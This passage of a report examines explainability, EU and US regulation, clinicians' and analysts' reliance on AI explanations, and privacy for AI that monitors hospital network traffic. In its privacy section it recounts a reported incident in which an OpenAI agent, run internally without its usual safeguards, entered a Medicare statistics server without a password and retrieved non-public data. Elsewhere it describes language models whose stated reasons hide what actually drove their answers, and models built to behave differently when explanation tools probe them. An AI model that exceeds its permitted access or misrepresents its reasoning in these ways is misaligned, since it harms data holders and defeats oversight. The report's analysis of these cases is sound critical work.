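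Informed consent is one reason to explain the AI to patients. Before an MRI scan, patients need to know the basic principles and the risks, but not every detail of the machine. Amann and colleagues apply the same standard to AI that supports medical decisions. They think a doctor should at least be able to say what the system takes in, what it does, what it produces and how it learned from examples. This argument is convincing for clinical AI but weaker for the pump's detector, since hospitals don't ask patients to consent to each security measure. A general notice that software monitors the devices and may restrict them would be more realistic.

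People also need an explanation to contest a decision. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) notes in a manual for businesses that people often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court. If the AI blocks the pump's link to the patient record, a dose may go unrecorded and someone may give it again. Without a record of what the AI did and why, the family can't tell whether to complain about the hospital, the security company or the pump's manufacturer.

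Rueda and colleagues argue from fair procedure, using the allocation of donated livers as their example. They agree that an accurate system may save the most lives and that this matters a great deal. But a patient who doesn't get a liver may still object that nobody can give the reasons for the decision, check them for bias or take responsibility for them. Their argument applies directly to network-management AI, which also distributes a scarce resource. If it repeatedly delays one ward's alarms so that another ward's get through, staff on the first ward deserve to know the rule.

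The most practical reason to explain a security AI's decisions is to find errors. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there but performed badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive-care patients. A detector could make a similar mistake if all the attacks in its training data came from one laboratory computer. A high Shapley value for that computer's address would expose the problem before a hospital relied on the product.

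### London's objection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London objects that requiring explainability holds AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, and they prescribe lithium although its mechanism is still uncertain. In a line that Rueda and colleagues quote, London writes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine." Doctors accept such treatments because studies have shown what they do. London would judge AI the same way, by testing whether its results are accurate.

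London also warns that requiring explanations could do harm. If an opaque system would catch 95 of 100 attacks and an explainable one only 90, requiring the explainable one would let through five more attacks that could injure patients.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on the tests having been done. Lithium went through clinical trials with patients, whereas researchers typically test network AI on recorded or laboratory traffic and measure whether it labels the traffic correctly, not what happens to patients. Test results can also go out of date, because a supplier may update the detector every month and attackers look for ways around it.

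A proper randomised trial would also be very large. If one hospital in ten suffered a serious attack each year and the AI halved that rate, the trial would need about 870 hospitals for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

False alarms are common enough for a single hospital to measure. It could run the detector for a month without letting it act, count the false alarms and work out which treatments each one would have interrupted. The hospital could therefore meet London's standard for false alarms, but the standard is much harder to meet for the rare attacks the hospital bought the system to stop.

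Explanations don't replace the missing trials, because a clear reason for a score is not evidence that the score is right. So London's argument is a good reason to test network AI much more than people do now, but not a good reason to leave it unexplained in the meantime. An explanation at least gives the analyst and the engineer a chance to catch a particular mistake. (Whether people really make better decisions with explanations is the subject of the next section.)

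### EU duties and their dates

The main transparency duty in the EU's AI Act, Article 13, applies to providers of "high-risk" systems. They must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks.

Hospitals can't rely on this duty yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit the duty where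 medical-device law gives equivalent protection.

The Omnibus also weakened a related duty on training. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that organisations no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently and need only take measures that support such understanding. An explanation may be of little use to a nurse who has never learned what the system does.

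Patients may have a separate right to an explanation under the Act, set out in its current form in the European Commission's *Article 86*. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk solely because it is part of a medical device, so the patient attached to the pump probably can't use this right.

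Article 86 has applied since August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use its right to an explanation before then.

### Is security AI high-risk?

AI used only for cybersecurity may be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules for critical infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives AI that monitors an energy grid's network traffic for intruders as an example of a system that is not high-risk. AI that merely optimises a digital network is not high-risk either.

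However, this exclusion is part of the Act's rules on critical infrastructure. Those rules cover digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals as such. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that a system outside those rules may still be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product.

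Two conditions then apply. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), cybersecurity AI can be a safety component if its failure could endanger health. Failures include false alarms as well as missed attacks. The Act itself, as amended by the Omnibus, now treats AI in general as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

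For the pump, the answer probably depends on who supplies the AI. If the manufacturer builds a detector into the pump and a false alarm could interrupt treatment, the detector is likely to be high-risk. If the hospital buys a separate product that monitors the whole network from the gateway, that product may not be part of any medical device, so the rules may not apply to it. The same mistake could harm the same patient in either case, so the choice of supplier is a poor basis for deciding whether the rules apply. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

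### Data protection law and the US rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where these GDPR rights don't already provide one.

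The EU's Court of Justice has made the GDPR rights more specific. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it heavily. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinical risk score falls outside Article 22 just because a person quickly signs off on it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula was not enough, and a bare list of Shapley values would probably fail for the same reason.

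The GDPR applies less clearly to the pump. If a nurse reads the alert and decides what to do, the decision is not solely automated. If the AI blocks the address by itself, the decision is about a device's traffic, and the patient would have to argue that it was also a significant decision about them.

A major US transparency rule is about to end. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Officials call the full set an AI "model card".

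*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new federal rule eliminates the model cards. ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, published the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It takes effect 60 days later, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The original proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removes only 14 but still eliminates the model cards.

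Model cards provided transparency about how well a tool such as a sepsis alert worked across many patients, but they did not explain why it had flagged a particular patient. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, although a small hospital may have little power to insist.

Another US law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, still gives developers a reason to explain individual recommendations. It exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The pump's detector falls outside both US rules because it gives no advice about treatment.

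## Do explanations improve decisions?

Rules such as the Cures Act exemption rest on the assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, and the result was discouraging.

### A trial with deliberately biased AI

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each person was due to see two cases without AI and six with it. The AI was a standard model in three of those six cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations showing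 what the model had focused on.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI moved them from that figure, in percentage points.

| AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased AI did much more harm than the standard AI did good. Explanations recovered about two points of the loss, an improvement that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even at the favourable end of that interval, more than a third of the harm would have remained.

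The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see that the model was using the wrong information, but on average this hardly helped them. However, the trial used written cases, and a doctor on a ward could go back and examine the patient.

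### How more trust can mean less safety

Studies of explanations may measure how much people say they trust the AI, how fast they decide, how often they agree with it, or how often they are right. Of these, how often people are right is the most closely related to patient safety, but it is also the hardest to measure because someone has to know the right answer.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Over-reliance means relying on a model when it is worse than the person's own judgement, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is better. Reliance is appropriate when people avoid both.

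For a yes-or-no decision, the share of correct decisions is:

p × a + (1 − p) × o

Here p is the share of the AI's advice that is correct, a is the share of correct advice that people follow, and o is the share of wrong advice that they override. Suppose the AI gives advice on 100 pump alerts and is right about 80 of them. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
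|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |
| Agreement with the AI | 72 | 88 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 16 |

Staff agree with the AI more often when it explains its advice, and a questionnaire would probably find that they trust it more. They make the same number of correct decisions, but they accept twice as much wrong advice. If some of that advice is to treat real attacks as harmless, patients are worse off.

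If an explanation makes all advice more persuasive, whether right or wrong, and raises acceptance by x, accuracy changes by x × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that the AI is right. Accuracy improves only if the AI is right more than half the time, so explanations of this kind would lower accuracy if they accompanied the alarms of a detector whose alarms are mostly false.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often people followed correct AI advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was correct for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice only 38–40% of the time, with or without explanations. Because most of the advice was correct, following it more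 often improved accuracy, even though people did not get better at spotting wrong advice.

In one study, an AI assessed each car's photographs and specifications separately before combining the two assessments. People followed the AI more when they could see that the assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more likely to be right in those cases. A pump alert that lists several matching warning signs might mislead an analyst in the same way. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create.

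### Results for clinicians

In the most favourable of the recent experiments, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when the AI also described and marked the features it had used. The difference is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They always saw the explanations in the second round, with the same images, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

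Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 days with the AI's estimate. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the image with earlier examples, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but chance could explain that further drop. Confidence rose slightly, while stated trust did not change significantly. Some participants did worse with explanations. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as participants' age or experience, predicted who would benefit, but ten people are too few to settle that question. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved.

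Insulin dosing is closer to the work of an infusion pump. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with an explainable AI system. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but they too became more confident, which is a little worrying.

Reviews report similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes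 a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it, and sometimes had no effect. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, not limited to medicine, in which AI help improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

Most of the benefit in these experiments came from the AI's answer. Explanations added a few points at best, and they made some people's decisions worse.

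### Results for security analysts

There is less evidence on security analysts, and much of it concerns what they say they want. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?*. Analysts wanted short summaries, evidence from their own organisation and a clear next step, and they tended to skip detailed feature scores when first checking an alert. They were also willing to accept a less accurate AI if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. A hospital that chooses the detector its analysts say they trust most might therefore buy one that misses more attacks.

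*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured decisions by having 12 analysts and 12 students each judge 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Style | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| "What would change the result" | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
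| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Of the four styles of explanation tested, written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices trusted them too readily. Style evidently matters. However, nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the four styles was better than none. It measured "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust, which doesn't show whether the AI deserved that trust. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

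*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects the most relevant information about an intrusion alert. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, each classified four alerts with all the information and four with the assistant's selection. With the selection, correct answers rose from 34 of 52 to 45 of 52 and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds, but participants reported slightly less trust. They saw explanations in both conditions, so the experiment is better evidence for showing less information than for providing explanations. The researchers also chose the alerts so that the AI tended to get half of them wrong, and a hospital's alerts would not have the same mix.

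Neither experiment compared professional analysts' decisions with and without explanations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes research on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate an alert as "scant". Developers often publish explanation tools without testing how they affect decisions. *PROVEX* (2025), for example, presents a tool for security analysts but leaves a user study and measures of stability to future work.

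### When an explanation helps people check

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI under some conditions. In the maze experiments of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the explanation traced the AI's route, so a person could check the answer by seeing whether the route crossed a wall. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they have an explanation.

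For the pump, the most useful distinction is probably whether an engineer can check the explanation. An engineer can check "The address is not on the manufacturer's list" in a minute, but would have to take "Address 0.50, volume 0.30" on trust. Reasons why the AI might be wrong can also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which such counter-explanations led to less over-reliance than the usual supporting ones. The pump's alert could add that the manufacturer updated this model last week, which would also explain a new address.

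### Explanations that change too easily

A person can check an explanation only if it stays reasonably stable. Suppose a detector scores the address and the data volume separately and uses the higher score. One night the address scores 0.71 and the volume 0.70, and the next night the scores are reversed. The alarm score is 0.71 both times, but an explanation that names the input responsible will change from the address to the volume. Shapley values would give the two inputs almost equal credit on both nights, so two accepted methods would also disagree about the same alarm.

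*Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (Bailo, Nittari and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations of medical AI can be unstable and that different explanation methods can disagree. It discusses two of these methods, SHAP and LIME. LIME makes many small changes to one case, records how the AI's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Because these changes are usually random, running LIME again can give a different explanation of the same case.

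Explanations can also depend on choices that their readers never see. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) used simulated workplace records to examine AI that detects staff misusing their access. The explanations identified five patterns of activity inside the model. Removing these patterns worsened the model's predictions, but no more on days of misuse than on normal days, so they did little to explain the misuse itself. Changing the comparison group of workers also changed which patterns were identified. A hospital investigating a nurse for looking up a neighbour's record should be very careful with evidence like this.

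### Explanations that an attacker can distort

In *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, Imam (2024) studied explanations for digital twins, which are computer copies of patients or equipment updated with live data. The experiment used a stroke-prediction model of the kind a twin might contain. Imam simulated an attacker who changes some of the labels in the data so that two-year-olds appear to be at risk of a stroke.

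The attack changed the explanations, but the accuracy of the best model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), stayed at 88%, so someone who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack. In SHAP's ranking, gender replaced body mass index as the second most important feature, and in another tool's ranking, type of work did.

The experiment is a useful warning, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. Before the attack, the model found only 24% of the strokes, and a model that always predicted "no stroke" would have been 95% accurate. The attack also changed the model, so the new explanations may have accurately described a corrupted model. A dishonest supplier could distort explanations more directly. LIME and SHAP test a model with artificial inputs, and a supplier could build a model that detects these inputs and produces harmless-looking outputs for them, while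 handling real traffic differently.

Imam suggests running several explanation tools and treating disagreement between them as a sign of attack. But LIME and SHAP ranked the features differently even before the attack, partly because LIME was explaining a single patient's case, so this method might constantly raise false alarms. Imam also notes that explanations can help attackers. A thief who learns that the detector reacts to large transfers can steal a little each night. Imam's proposal to give each person only the detail they need would limit this risk and would also suit the nurse.

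### Do language models give their real reasons?

Language models can turn a detector's feature scores into readable sentences, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this as a natural use for them. The sentences can't be more reliable than the scores, and the model may add a plausible reason that didn't come from the scores.

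If the language model made the decision itself, its explanation is more generated text, not a record of the calculation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations generally gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. Those models are old now, but fluent prose is still not evidence that an explanation is accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that most explanation methods, including written reasons, make a system look more interpretable than it is.

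An engineer can test an explanation by changing the input it cites and running the case again. For example, if a result is attributed to a new address, the engineer can replace that address with a familiar one. If the result stays the same, the new address was at least not necessary for it, and the explanation needs further checking.

### Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current methods cannot reassure a clinician about a single patient. A heat map on an X-ray shows which areas were important to the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered or whether the model used them sensibly. Clinicians tend to assume that the model relied on the features they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely instead on thorough testing,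 including tests at hospitals that did not supply the training data. Their complaint is that current explanations don't do what people want from them, while London thinks medicine can do without explanations.

Supporters of explanations usually reply that they still help developers and auditors find faults, and Ghassemi and colleagues largely agree. A clinician sees one heat map while a patient waits, but an auditor can examine a thousand, notice that the model keeps highlighting bones, and test whether hiding the bones changes the diagnosis. However, Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model was relying on misleading patterns, so even an audit may miss a fault.

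The trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports the critics' argument about single decisions. That argument is weaker when applied to readable models, whose rules are the explanation, although people may still trust such a model too much.

### How a hospital could test explanations

A nurse can understand an alert and still follow bad advice, so testing understanding is not enough. Before relying on explanations for the pump, the hospital could run checks that need no staff. It could generate the explanation for the same alert 20 times, make trivial changes to the traffic, and see whether the main reason stays the same. It could also change the input cited as the main reason and see whether the score changes.

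The next step is an experiment in which the hospital randomly assigns the people who will receive the alerts to three groups. The first sees only the AI's recommendation, the second also sees the real explanation, and the third sees the recommendation with a shuffled explanation, taken from a different alert. A study by He and colleagues used shuffled explanations in a similar way. If the real and shuffled explanations work equally well, their content is not helping.

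The alerts used to test explanations must include wrong advice, both false alarms and missed attacks. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports higher accuracy, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the study could not detect over-reliance. The hospital should record separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice, as well as how long they take.

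Suppose staff override 40% of wrong advice without explanations, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 60% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group must make about 97 decisions on wrong advice, or more if one person's decisions resemble each other, as they tend to. If each person judges ten wrong recommendations and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 184 decisions or 19 people per group. A test with three groups would therefore need 57 people. A large hospital can find that many nurses, but few have that many security analysts. Several hospitals could run the analysts' test together, or require it in the supplier's contract.

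The hospital might require that staff who see the explanation override at least 60% of wrong advice, follow correct advice at a rate no more than five percentage points below that of the group without explanations, and still decide within a minute. If the explanation fails this test, the hospital can leave it out of the night-time alert and keep it in the log, where an engineer has time to check it the next morning.

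## What does privacy require of AI that reads medical traffic?

The log an engineer uses to check an alert about a medical pump is also a record of a patient's treatment. It shows when the pump was running, which servers it contacted and how much data it sent. A hospital can keep the log confidential by restricting access to it, but the patient may still object if the hospital's security company uses it to develop another product.

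Privacy is broader than confidentiality because it also covers what people with permission learn about a patient and how they use it. Loi and colleagues treat confidentiality as a means to privacy, and they include the privacy of groups, such as a patient and the staff who need to talk freely about the patient's care. In the case of the security company, everyone who reads the log has permission, but privacy is still violated.

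### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then made the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

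OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent.

OpenAI told the government that its own review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. If that is correct, the breach of confidentiality may not have violated any patient's privacy. However, unpublished statistics can also identify people, such as when a table shows that one person in a small town had a rare treatment. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the data are now public and that OpenAI apologised for both the breach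 and its slow response.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. A reporting deadline would need a defined starting point. The EU's GDPR gives organisations 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it. A similar rule would have cut the 29 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

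A hospital that lets an AI agent read its network needs to limit what the agent can reach, because even an agent with an ordinary, harmless task can enter parts of the network it has no reason to access.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

The privacy requirement for the pump described earlier in this report let the AI read the addresses, times and sizes of messages but not their contents. Encryption hides the contents but usually leaves the other details visible, and these can reveal a surprising amount.

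In *A Smart Home Is No Castle* (2017), Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster recorded the encrypted traffic of four household devices, including a sleep monitor. They could tell from the rate of the monitor's traffic when its user went to bed and got up. In *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (2010), Chen, Wang and colleagues examined a health website that suggested illnesses as a person typed. Each letter produced a list of a slightly different size, so an eavesdropper could work out the illness from the sizes of the encrypted replies.

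A hospital's security AI is better placed than either set of researchers because it monitors every device for months. These examples are invented, but none requires reading a message.

| The AI reads | What this may reveal about a patient | What this may reveal about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | A home monitor contacts a server that supports only one type of heart implant | A nurse's phone keeps visiting a recruitment site |
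| Times | A pump sends a burst of messages whenever someone changes the dose | A doctor's tablet is idle for two hours of a night shift |
| Volumes | A scanner sends far more images than a routine check-up needs | One account opens many more records than its colleagues' accounts |

Most of these inferences are uncertain. The doctor with the idle tablet, for example, may have spent two hours resuscitating someone. But a manager may act on a wrong one, and anyone who also has the bed list or the staff rota can identify the person it is about.

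The pump's original privacy test would miss all of this, because it looked for names, patient numbers and prescriptions in the AI's files, and a log of dose changes at bed 12 contains none of them. The hospital should treat the traffic log as health information. A 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice supports this. In a case about an online pharmacy called Lindenapotheke, the court held that a customer's order for medicines counts as health data even without a prescription, because someone can infer the customer's health from it.

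One technical defence is padding, which makes every message the same size. If a pump's typical message is 200 bytes and the hospital pads it to 1,500, the pump sends 7.5 times as much data. Sending dummy messages at regular intervals also hides the timing, but uses more battery and bandwidth. Padding also hides the unusual volumes that a detector relies on. A sensible arrangement for a home monitor is to pad its traffic on the public internet and remove the padding at the hospital's gateway. That protects the patient from outsiders, but the hospital's own AI still has access to everything, so the hospital also needs rules about what the AI may keep and who may use it.

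### Five requirements for the traffic log

Contextual integrity, the idea of privacy behind the pump's original requirement, raises questions about the log's whole life. The figures below are again invented.

| Subject | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The AI records the address, time and size of each connection, under a code that only the hospital can link to a bed | An outsider with the log, but not the code list, tries to match 50 devices to beds and does no better than chance |
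| Purpose | Staff search the log only to investigate attacks and faults, never to assess colleagues | Every search carries an incident number, and an auditor checks 50 searches a month against real incidents |
| Retention | The system deletes individual connections after 30 days, except those in an open investigation, and keeps only daily totals | Testers plant marked records and look for them on day 31 in the log, the backups and the supplier's systems |
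| Access | The supplier's engineers see coded records only, and only during a repair the hospital has approved | A tester with a supplier's account tries to log in without approval and to look up a bed |
| Training | The supplier trains on the hospital's traffic only if the hospital has separately agreed | The hospital adds traffic from invented devices and checks whether the supplier's next model recognises them |

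The collection test is the most likely to fail. A pump that stops transmitting when a patient leaves for surgery is easy to match to a bed, whatever code identifies the pump. If outsiders can make that match, the hospital could round times to the nearest ten minutes in any copy that leaves the building and keep the exact times inside.

Security staff will probably object to the 30-day limit, with good reason. Intruders sometimes go unnoticed in a network for months, and investigators then want to know how the intruders got in. Daily totals would show that a pump had been sending unusual amounts of data since March, though not where each message went. The hospital could also keep a list of outside addresses for a year without recording which pump contacted them. These records would give investigators most of what they need while revealing little that identifies a patient.

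Training needs its own requirement because what the model learned from a log remains after the supplier erases the log, and retraining without one hospital's data may be expensive. The planted devices provide some evidence of misuse, but a model that doesn't recognise them may still have learned from the rest of the log.

### Federated learning, step by step

A single hospital sees few attacks, so its detector would benefit from other hospitals' experience. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. In the standard version, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, training proceeds in rounds:

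1. A central server sends the current model to the participating hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own traffic, which changes the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output).
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights, or the changes to them, and keeps its traffic.
4. The server averages the weights and gives hospitals with more data more influence.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

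The average in the fourth step is w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ, where wₖ is the weight from hospital k, nₖ is the number of records that hospital trained on and n is the total number of records across all hospitals. Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records give the feature "new address" weights of 2, 3 and 4. The shared weight is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.5.

No traffic log leaves a hospital, which removes the most obvious risk. But the updates are calculated from the logs, and a recipient can sometimes use them to work out what the logs contain. For example, a simple detector might multiply each feature by a weight, add a constant and turn the total into a probability. If a hospital takes one training step on a single record, the change in each weight equals the change in the constant multiplied by that record's value for the feature. If the constant changes by 0.02,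 the weight for connections per hour by 0.74 and the weight for megabytes sent by 0.05, the server can divide each weight's change by 0.02 to find that the device made 37 connections an hour and sent 2.5 megabytes.

When a step uses thousands of records, the same division gives only a blend of them. Neural networks are also harder to reverse, but they are not safe. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han started with random data and adjusted it until it produced the same update as the real data. They recovered recognisable images from small batches. A hospital can reduce the risk by training on large batches before it sends an update.

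Another protection is secure aggregation, in which each pair of hospitals shares a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If their updates are 5 and 3 and the random number is 100, one sends 105 and the other sends −97. The server can work out only the total, 8. But because it can't inspect individual updates, an attacker who controls one hospital's computers could send a harmful update that trains the model to ignore an attack.

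Neither measure prevents someone from using the finished model to learn about the patients in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) showed that someone who can only query a model may be able to tell whether a particular record was in its training data. One of the datasets tested covered hospital stays in Texas. If a model's training data came from patients with one type of implant, knowing that a person's record is in the data reveals that they have the implant.

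### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient's data, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε makes the results with and without the patient harder to tell apart. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the patient's data as without them. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a patient was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

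Suppose a national agency publishes the number of patients whose pumps have contacted the unknown address. Before publishing, it adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one patient can change the count, divided by ε. Each patient adds at most one to the count, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

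If the true count is 3,000, this noise hardly matters, since a typical error is about 0.1%. If the true count is 3, the published figure will be zero or lower about 11% of the time, which can hide a small outbreak. If the true count is zero, the published figure will be 3 or more just as often, which can look like an outbreak when there is none.

The guarantee also weakens with each release. If the agency publishes the same count with fresh noise every day for 30 days, anyone can average the figures and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.5. The ε values add up to 15, which is practically no protection. The agency must therefore set a total "privacy budget" and stop publishing when it runs out.

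The amount of noise needed also depends on what the agency counts. One pump may make 10,000 connections, so a count of connections would need 10,000 times as much noise to give the pump's patient the same protection. A supplier might instead protect each connection separately and advertise a small ε, but that would do little to protect a patient with 10,000 connections. A hospital comparing products should ask whether ε applies to a patient, a device or a single message.

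### The trouble with rare attacks

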